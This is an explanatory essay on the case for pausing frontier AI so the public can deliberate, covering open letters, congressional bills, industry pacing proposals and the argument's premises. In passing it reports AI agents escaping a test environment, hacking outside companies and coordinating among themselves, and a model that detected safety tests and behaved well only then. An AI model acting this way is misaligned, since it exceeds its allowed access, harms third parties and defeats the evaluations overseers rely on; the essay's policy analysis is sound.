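# Pausing frontier AI to give the public time to decide: the argument and the objections

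## What a pause in frontier AI is, and who has asked for one

A pause in frontier AI is a halt in training AI models beyond a set level, either for a limited time or until a stated condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training that would go beyond them. A handful of American companies lead the field in 2026, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, computer scientists, campaigners and, more recently, a United States senator have called for a pause. A common complaint among them is that the technology is moving faster than citizens and their representatives can decide what they want from it.

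### What would stop and what would go on

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, as Phillips reported in *Call Me A Radical* (2026). Developers set the parameters through a training run, in which computers work through an enormous body of text and other data, predict what comes next, and adjust the parameters after each error to make the next prediction a little better. The first stage, pretraining, can last months. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Training takes computing power ("compute"), which means many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town.

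A pause would stop new training runs above a set threshold and leave finished models alone. A law firm could keep drafting contracts with Claude, and a start-up could keep building products on today's models. There is less agreement on where to set the threshold. The best-known proposal, from 2023, set it at GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A bill in the House of Representatives on emergency shutdowns instead covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A threshold based on a named model is easy to understand but soon out of date. One based on cost stays useful longer, but better methods let developers reach the same capability while spending less than the limit. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore wants to halt progress in frontier algorithms themselves, as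 Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

People also use the word "pause" for quite different measures. A slowdown, which its supporters in 2026 call pacing, lowers the rate of progress without halting it. Definitions of pacing differ on whether it can include a complete stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which is broad enough to include a stop. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, excludes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

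A company can halt its own training. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a halt doesn't bind other companies, and the company can end it whenever it chooses. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to include other developers. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, and the other developers do the same when they hear of the result. Because a test result triggers the pause, the scheme doesn't require the public to take part.

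A moratorium is a pause imposed by law or formal agreement, so it binds even companies that would rather continue. Most existing moratoria are on data centre construction and limit AI development only indirectly. They do not stop anyone from training on chips already installed, so a company could start its largest training run ever on the day such a law took effect. A shortage of new capacity would constrain training over some years, but it might change very little at the frontier in the first months.

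### What the time is for

Advocates want the time for several purposes, which they often mix in a single speech. The most familiar is safety research. Christiano argues, in Mowshowitz's account, that developers should hold off until their security and their alignment work (getting AI systems to do what people intend) can cope with stronger models. Others want time to write rules. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a group that began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 for a halt to all frontier development. He argues that a pause would let a slow-moving Congress draft good legislation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

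The remaining purpose, and the one at issue here, is public deliberation, which means informed discussion where citizens give and hear reasons in order to reach a judgement on a public decision. Researchers and legislators cannot do this for them. Even if researchers proved that they could control a machine far more intelligent than any human, people might still not want one, or might want it only under public ownership or after some settlement about jobs. A legislature could also pass a competent safety statute in a month without consulting the public. So it is worth checking what each proposal would have the public do with the time, which is often very little.

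### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The modern debate starts with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

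The letter's democratic argument takes up one paragraph. The signers asked whether machines should fill the channels of information with propaganda, whether they should take over all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might replace us. They held that "unelected tech leaders" must not settle these questions. For the six months of the pause, they proposed that laboratories and independent experts write shared safety protocols, and that developers work with policymakers on regulators, audits, watermarks, liability and research funding, but they proposed no way for citizens to answer the questions.

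No laboratory adopted the pause and no government imposed one. Musk now heads xAI, one of the competing laboratories. In 2026 Amodei said that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. This is a fair objection to a pause for safety research, but a weaker one to a pause for public deliberation, since people did not need a dangerous model to discuss whether they wanted their work automated.

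In October 2025, the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could go ahead safely and keep the technology under control, and until the plan also had "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

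The target is narrower than in 2023, and the prohibition has no end date. It covers only superintelligence, so present-day models and any successors short of that are exempt. The public also has a much stronger position, close to a veto, because scientific agreement alone would not lift the ban. The statement leaves open how anyone would establish public buy-in. It drew more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute lists signatories who seldom appear together, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck and Mary Robinson. No government has adopted the prohibition.

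### From data centres to a ban

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, brought the argument into Congress. In late 2025 he became the first member to back a moratorium on new data centres, and most Democrats asked about it at the time said no, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). He was concerned about both jobs and the lack of debate. He said on CNN that Congress had not spent "one single word of serious discussion" on the most consequential technology in history, as Bowden reported in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. He argues that a moratorium would give democracy "a chance to catch up".

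On 25 March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought forward a bill that would put an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres until national safeguards are in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The safeguards must ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI neither raises electricity prices nor harms communities and the environment. To address the worry that building would move abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. Sanders defended the bill as a matter of "serious public debate and democratic oversight". But the safeguards his office lists are results for Congress to secure by law, so the moratorium could end without that debate taking place.

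Congress has not passed the bill, but more than 100 communities had already enacted data-centre moratoria when Sanders announced it, and twelve states were working on their own, according to his office. By August, Axios had found candidates across the political spectrum who favoured state-level pauses on data centres, while the Democrats thought likely to run for president in 2028 avoided the question of pausing AI itself. The popularity of these local measures is weak evidence of support for a pause in frontier AI, because residents can vote against a data centre over their electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence.

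In August 2026 Sanders turned from buildings to AI models, writing to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to ask them to pause development. He reminded them of their companies' past promises, noting that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if its models ever reached a critical threshold, until strong safeguards were in place. He warned that the Senate would act if the companies did nothing. Sanders gave the letter first to Axios, which reported it in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

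On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. It would also halt advanced AI development short of superintelligence until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

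The bill restricts the technology more than the 2025 statement does, but gives the public a smaller role. The statement's prohibition could end with the public's agreement, while the bill's ban is permanent and its pause ends when a regulator, advised by a board of experts, is ready. Sanders said in the same announcement that the American people must determine the future of humanity, and under his bill they would do so through their elected representatives. That may be enough, but the pause is still meant to give time for writing rules, even though its justification is democratic.

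Bernie Sanders's slogan that week was "Pause AI Development NOW". According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered with "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* reports that Sanders also wanted an international pause, with an agreement between the United States and China, but left open how governments would define, enforce and eventually lift it.

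### Pacing, the industry's alternative

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for something milder than a pause. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but took no position on when to use those tools. OpenAI endorsed the letter and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as Mowshowitz also records. The statement mentions society at large once, as one of the parties that may need to buy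 time, and gives citizens no part in deciding whether to do so.

Amodei's September essay went further by calling for the slowdown to begin. He had changed his mind because AI systems were now helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to negotiate terms with authoritarian ones.

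Most of the time gained, perhaps a year or two, would go to alignment research. But Amodei also wrote that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and he listed more time for "the necessary public deliberations" as a benefit. So the head of a leading AI company accepts the premise of the deliberation argument but rejects a pause. Under his approach, safety work would set the schedule, and the public would get extra time as a by-product.

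Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk replied that "Dario is right", as reported in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The governments were less receptive. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race produces bad results but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Pacing by agreement among companies can slow development but still leave the decision with the companies, which is a problem for anyone who wants the public to decide.

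### The position in December 2026

No general pause in frontier AI is in force, whether by law or by agreement among the companies.

Congress has enacted no limit on frontier training, despite much debate. In September, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The Senate then had three proposals, from Sanders, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, but no timetable for a vote, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after a serious incident. It was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to customers and incidents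 outside structured testing, whereas the breach that preceded it began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. They take control in January but have no agreed plan on AI. Associated Press reports that the leading ideas are federal safety standards, independent evaluation, compulsory reporting of incidents and transparency rules, and that members have yet to agree on whether federal law should override state law. A pause is not among the leading ideas, but Sanders demanded one again on the Senate floor on 2 December, when he called AI a national emergency. As a sign of the public mood, he cited local ballots in which, by his count, voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to stop or limit new data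 centres (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*).

The White House prefers what Trump calls self-policing. In September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord leaves room for later regulation but does not require anyone to stop or slow a training run.

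The companies have voluntarily gone a little beyond the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that careful developers can build AI safely. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants Congress, among other measures, to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in favour of evolving limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, without specifying one, according to Phillips. Amazon released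 Ergo the next day, free for anyone to download and modify.

Critics doubt both the measures and the intent behind them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told reporters that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay, but pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had backed would have overridden certain state laws and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. Casar replied to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Casar's bill contains the only general pause now before Congress. It will need the votes of a Democratic majority whose leading figures have so far avoided the subject.

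## The argument in steps, and where each step can fail

The case for pausing AI so that the public can decide has more parts than its advocates usually write down. Set out in full, it has seven premises:

1. The choice of what AI to build belongs to the public.
2. A few companies now make that choice.
3. Further building closes off options that the public might have wanted.
4. The public cannot reach a sound judgement in the time left.
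5. A pause would add time.
6. People would use the time to deliberate, and companies and governments would obey the result.
7. The gain would exceed the cost of the delay.

Only premise 1 is purely about values, and no discovery about AI could settle it. The claims about who decides now, whether a pause would add time and whether anyone would use that time are factual, even where the facts are hard to get. The remaining claims mix facts and values. For instance, whether people can undo a technical step is a factual question, but they have to decide which options they would mind losing. Economists can estimate the harm a delay would do by making medical treatments arrive later, but citizens would still disagree about how much of that harm to accept for the sake of self-government.

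The claim that a few companies decide is only partly true. Elected bodies have limited where companies may build, but Congress has left the companies to choose what to train. Sanders made the broader claim in February 2026, when Denver announced a moratorium on data centres, and he blamed "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". But Denver had just used its own power, and the state of New York has passed a moratorium too, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, so elected bodies can act when they want to.

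How many options building closes off depends on what the companies build next. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that anyone may download, such as Amazon's Ergo. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might be unable to reverse anything.

The premise that more time would help the public decide fails if citizens already know what they want, or if the subject would be beyond them however long they had. A pause also gains less time than it lasts if chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime, and it may gain none if rivals carry on.

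The weakest step may be the assumption that the time would be used well. In *The world needs a time out on AI development* (2023), Rosenberg and Kremidas-Courtney urged democracies to pause AI development until their governments and institutions could get ahead of the technology. They noted that earlier technological revolutions took five to ten years, and that governments still often acted only after much of the damage was done. They meant this as a warning about a faster technology, but it also suggests that governments had lacked something besides time.

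### Three reasons for wanting the time

A signature on the 2023 letter reveals little about the signer's argument. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and one signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. The study is a student project with a small sample and no peer review, but it is a good reason to read what individual advocates have written. Their democratic reasons for a pause are legitimacy, better decisions and keeping options open, and each depends on different premises.

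**Legitimacy.** On this view, people should consent to whatever transforms their lives, even if they choose what the companies would have chosen. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, gave her reasons for signing in a 2023 *Washington Post* column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*. She doubted that American democracy was ready to govern generative AI and objected to letting "a few engineers at a small number of labs" set the direction for everyone (quoted in *Untouched by human hands*, Digby's Blog).

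That objection would stand even if the engineers chose well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reviews the philosophy behind it while asking whether a superintelligence could ever have the right to govern. Demonstrably producing better policies would not give an agent that right. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) grounds democratic authority in public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A laboratory that guessed the public's wishes perfectly would still fall short, because the public would have had no part in the choice. An advocate of legitimacy therefore has to defend the claims that the choice belongs to the public and that companies now make it, but needn't show that the public would choose differently or that the step is irreversible.

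**Better decisions.** Allen also makes this argument in her column. She wanted a pause for "collective learning" about what people had created, how to govern it and how to hold its users to account. She also thought a pause would let democracies experiment with AI tools in their own work, for example to improve public comment on proposed regulations. That part, at least, is feasible, since existing models would stay in use.

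Public discussion can improve a decision because people in different positions know different things. A nurse may know how a diagnostic tool fails on a night shift even if its developer does not. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that open procedures let the people affected bring in private information, contest outcomes and demand justifications. According to *Cognitive Comparability*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the stronger claim that deliberation among people who think differently outperforms individual experts, however capable. A defender of a pause needs only the weaker claim that broad discussion would catch some errors that companies and regulators miss. But the decision improves only if the discussion also changes what companies and regulators do.

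Another signatory, a former Google employee writing in The Conversation, used Stewart Brand's model of "pace layers" to make a similar case. Brand holds that in a healthy civilisation, technology and commerce move fast, while law and culture move slowly and keep things stable. The signatory argued that slowing AI would leave room for thoughtful conversation among different kinds of people. But if law always moves more slowly than technology, the gap between them would start to open again as soon as a fixed-length pause ended.

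**Keeping options open.** Waiting is more valuable when the next step is irreversible. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, who said that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but may get only one chance with AI.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a step has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 100. Waiting a year would reveal which, but would lose 10. If people can reverse a bad result and lose only 5, going ahead at once is worth 47.5 on average (half of 100, less half of 5). Waiting is worth 40 (half of 100, less 10), so they should go ahead and learn by doing. If they can't reverse a bad result, they should wait, because going ahead is worth zero on average and waiting is still worth 40.

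Much democratic theory favours learning by doing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees citizens' ability to revise decisions after experiencing the consequences as one of democracy's strengths. Her account supports a pause only where such revision would be impossible. Elmore and De Simone, of the campaign group PauseAI US, think that superintelligence is such a case even if it does what people intend. They expect that people would defer to it on one hard decision after another until it made all the important ones, locking their descendants into a future they had no say in. The writer Erik Hoel, who also signed in 2023, makes the same point in *The Intrinsic Perspective* (2026), citing Thomas Paine's principle that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it. That principle also counts against a permanent ban, although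 a later legislature can repeal one.

The example above assumes that people learn something during the year's wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the same problem for safety research in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system, so he tends to favour moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The public is in a similar position on some questions. For instance, people may learn little by discussing how a machine that nobody has built would behave.

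### Whether the choice belongs to the public

The value premise usually rests on the affected-persons principle, which *The Right to AI* (2025) takes from the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas. The principle is that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected. A company could meet this requirement by consulting the public and then proceeding as planned. To justify a pause, an advocate needs the stronger claim that the public's answer should be binding.

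Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician and another signatory of the 2023 letter, reaches the same conclusion through an argument about consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He argues that the heads of AI companies are gambling with eight billion lives and have asked almost nobody for consent.

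Häggström admits that the medical model of consent does not scale up. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could refuse a technology, nobody could build anything that affected many people. Yet the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This gives up more than it may seem to. The taxi story works because no passenger may be put at risk against her will, but a majority vote would do that to the minority, so the argument is left with only a claim to an equal say.

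One objection critics raise even to that claim is that the public already decides, through the governments it elects and the products it buys. Rosenberg and Kremidas-Courtney note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Those users signed up voluntarily. But customers decide only whether a finished product is useful to them. They have no say over the next training run, and neither do people who never bought the product but may still lose their jobs to AI.

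Elections are a better answer, since voters chose both the president who refused to slow AI and the Congress that has passed no limit. A legislature may also have good reasons to leave a matter alone. Häggström replies that an election confers consent only if the question was at issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. The Democrats who won in November 2026 have no agreed plan on AI, so their victory is hard to read as an instruction about frontier training. Allen would not be satisfied with handing the decision to officials, either. *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, an essay she co-wrote, warns that the race to build AI concentrates power in public and private hands that democracies cannot hold to account. These replies show that existing consent is weak, but not that a special process is necessary, because a normal election fought over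 AI would also be enough.

Another objection is that nobody asked the public's permission for the steam engine, electricity or the internet, and most people are glad to have them. Elmore and De Simone answer that earlier tools had no goals of their own, and that looking back only at the successes makes technology seem safe. The Future of Life Institute adds in its 2023 letter that society has stopped some technologies, among them human cloning. Häggström recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, a report judged it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere but called for more work on the question, and the test went ahead.

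Advocates of the consent argument have to explain why AI needs the public's prior consent when electricity, which also transformed people's lives, did not. Their best reasons are that nobody can opt out of AI, that the change may be permanent, and that the worst outcome is everyone's death. Superintelligence plausibly meets all three conditions. It is much less clear that the next version of Claude does, so the consent argument supports a ban on superintelligence more strongly than a pause in all frontier training.

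It is also unclear which public has to agree. The leading companies are American, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. A signatory of the 2025 statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence while only some would share the benefits. Elmore and De Simone list a global referendum as one possible condition for going ahead, but no institution exists to hold one. A partial reply is that Americans would be deciding for the rest of the world if they allowed their companies to risk everyone's lives, but would impose no such risk on anyone by forbidding it.

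But a pause would also harm some people. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. By the same principle, they deserve a hearing before anyone imposes a pause, since it affects them too. An advocate can answer that a short pause works like a court's temporary injunction, which preserves the status quo while the parties make their case, but this answer gets weaker the longer the pause lasts.

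### An illustrative sum

The better-decisions version can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose that deliberation during a pause has a 0.5 probability of reaching a clear result, and that a clear result has a 0.2 probability of changing what companies and governments do. The pause then has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 probability of changing the decision, so it is worthwhile only if the value of the changed decision is more than ten times the loss from the delay.

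A designer can also use the two probabilities to decide where to put the effort. Deliberation that always reached a clear result would lower the threshold from ten to five. A promise from governments to follow the result would lower the threshold from ten to 2.5 if it raised the 0.2 to 0.8.

Two other corrections raise the threshold. First, the public might have forced the same change without a pause. If the chance of that is 0.05, the pause adds only 0.05 of the original 0.1, and the changed decision must be worth twenty times what is lost through delay. This is a real possibility, since the 2023 letter set off a wide debate although no laboratory stopped, and many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed to get attention. Second, deliberation can make a decision worse. If one change in five does as much harm as each of the others does good, the average change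 is worth only 0.6 of V, and the original threshold rises from ten to about seventeen.

Bostrom's figures give some idea of C. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 31 million in six months. If a six-month pause delayed superintelligence by six months, and superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths, the pause would lose 31 million lives. These assumptions strongly favour Bostrom. Ten times that loss is 310 million lives, or about 4% of the people now alive, so the changed decision would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about four percentage points. Häggström, who puts the present risk well into double digits, could find that plausible. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% could not, and would have to look for the gain elsewhere, such as in how people share work and power. A pause would also have other drawbacks,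 including the burden of enforcing it.

Bostrom's simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. In this model, the average person has 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. Bostrom counts only people now alive and says the analysis does not by itself imply a policy. One of Häggström's objections is that Bostrom never mentions consent in the paper. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who would otherwise die, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate, even when the odds favor surgery.

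The sum therefore doesn't apply to the legitimacy version of the argument, which doesn't depend on how likely the public is to change the companies' plans. If the public deliberates and then endorses those plans, the sum counts the pause as a pure loss. For someone who cares about legitimacy, the pause has still succeeded, because people have agreed to a risk that others were about to take for them.

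The 0.2 in the sum could be low because the public mostly agrees with the companies, or because companies and governments would ignore a "no". The first doesn't undermine consent, but in the second case nobody has really asked for it. So an advocate of legitimacy must show that a refusal would have stopped the work, even if the public never refuses.

She must also show that people understood the question. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces political legitimacy to informed consent and argues that nobody can commit to something they do not understand. A confused debate would fail this test even if it happened to produce a better policy. The paper also accepts that good outcomes count towards legitimacy to some extent, so a right to be asked does not justify a delay of unlimited length.

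The 0.5 raises a different problem. If deliberation ends without a clear result, someone who supports the pause in order to improve decisions can let training resume, and the only harm is from the delay. But someone who supports it for the sake of legitimacy cannot treat a divided public as one that has agreed. Her pause has no obvious end unless she says beforehand what would count as an answer in that case.

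## Deciding what the public is asked and what would end the pause

### "Pause to do what?"

Sanders (2026) called for an immediate pause on 3 September 2026 in *Pause AI Development NOW*. He opened with messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another during the summer's break-in, such as "We should obey collective", and then quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of how the agents had organised themselves to support his case. Patel replied on X that pausing at that moment would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and that anyone who wants a pause needs "a clear story for why you're pausing".

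According to Tech Times UK, Patel would still support a pause shortly before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating rate. Developers would use the time to make sure that they could monitor the systems, and that the systems reliably did what people intended and could align their successors. But he doubted that a global pause could last, and noted that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during one.

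Bostrom argues that if hardware and algorithms keep improving while training stops, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends. He thinks this would be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no practice living with the systems in between. A pause that comes too early could also use up public patience. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one later, when it would do more good. On this view, a pause could leave the world less safe even if the public used it very well.

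The best reply came on Patel's own podcast in November, from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence within a year that could overthrow the government. He wants to halt algorithmic progress until the companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft. As Patel (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Paul Christiano*, China could otherwise steal the superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. So the late pause that Patel prefers may be possible only if an earlier one has made the laboratories secure. Christiano's proposal doesn't deal with the chips that pile up in the meantime or give the public anything to do, but it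 does give the pause a purpose and a condition for ending it.

Sanders has given a more democratic reason. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders told a Stanford audience that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming. The New Yorker Radio Hour describes his data-centre moratorium as a way to allow time for research and public input. He could therefore answer Patel that people need time to find out what is happening and decide what they want.

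A pause might not teach the public what is at stake. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, is headed "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Citizens could not settle that disagreement by discussing it for six months, but they could say what they would want in either case. A pause for deliberation therefore needs a question that people can answer without first knowing who is right.

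### Which questions citizens can settle

Organisers could ask the public whether anyone should build superintelligence, how fast AI should advance, which kinds of system to allow, who should control the most powerful ones, and who should gain from them. Each question involves value judgements, which citizens are as qualified as anyone to make, as well as technical matters that experts understand better.

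Whether to build superintelligence depends partly on how likely it is to escape control, which a vote can't establish. But experts have no special authority to say what risk of disaster is worth taking for a cure for cancer, or whether people should want a machine that outthinks them even if it is safe. It is therefore most useful to ask the public what would have to be true before they agreed to building superintelligence.

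When asked how fast AI should advance, people can weigh faster medical progress against more time to adjust. Turning their answer into a rule requires a way to measure AI progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. If he is right, no regulator could carry out a public decision to halve the present speed.

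The debate about kinds of system has centred on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones. Ezra Klein called for a ban on it in the *New York Times* in September (cited in the notes to Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Citizens can decide whether they want people to stay in charge of AI research. But AI already helps to build its successors, and deciding how much help counts as self-improvement takes technical knowledge.

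The questions of who controls AI and how its gains are shared are the least technical. Sharing the gains is a poor reason for a pause, because a legislature can tax AI companies or compensate workers while training continues. Control is harder to put off, since whoever had a superintelligence might be able to refuse any later settlement. A pause makes most sense for questions that need answers before the next system is built, which favours asking the public whether to build superintelligence and who would control it.

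The same division applies to the work of a citizens' assembly. An assembly is well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate did similar work when it turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should carry the burden. Specialists, not an assembly, should investigate why a group of agents escaped from a test, because the work requires expertise and speed, and some of the details might be dangerous to share.

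An assembly can set limits before an emergency, such as how long officials may keep a system shut down without asking the legislature, and can judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. It cannot manage the emergency as it unfolds. Citizens would take part in both the start and the review of a pause without having to diagnose software faults.

The two kinds of question can still be hard to separate. Suppose an assembly decides that nobody may launch a system with more than a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Specialists then have to determine whether a particular system meets that limit, and they may not be able to. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes Astra, an OpenAI model that was extremely good at hacking. Astra detected that it was being tested in about half the safety tests, so its good behaviour proved little. The testers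 told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An assembly that sets a limit should therefore also decide what happens when the testers are unsure. Citizens can answer that question because it is about who bears the burden of proof, and their answer could matter more than whether the limit is 1% or 2%.

### What would end the pause

A fixed date is the simplest end condition because the legislature writes it into the law and nobody has to declare the pause over. But the pause ends on that day even if the public has decided nothing, so companies can simply wait. In his work on safety testing, Bostrom compares a fixed delay with a rule that depends on test results. Unlike a fixed delay, the rule allows an early launch when the results are good and a longer wait when they are bad. But he adds that testing is worth much less if the people in charge won't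 let the results change their decision. Public deliberation is also worth much less if they won't let its outcome change their decision.

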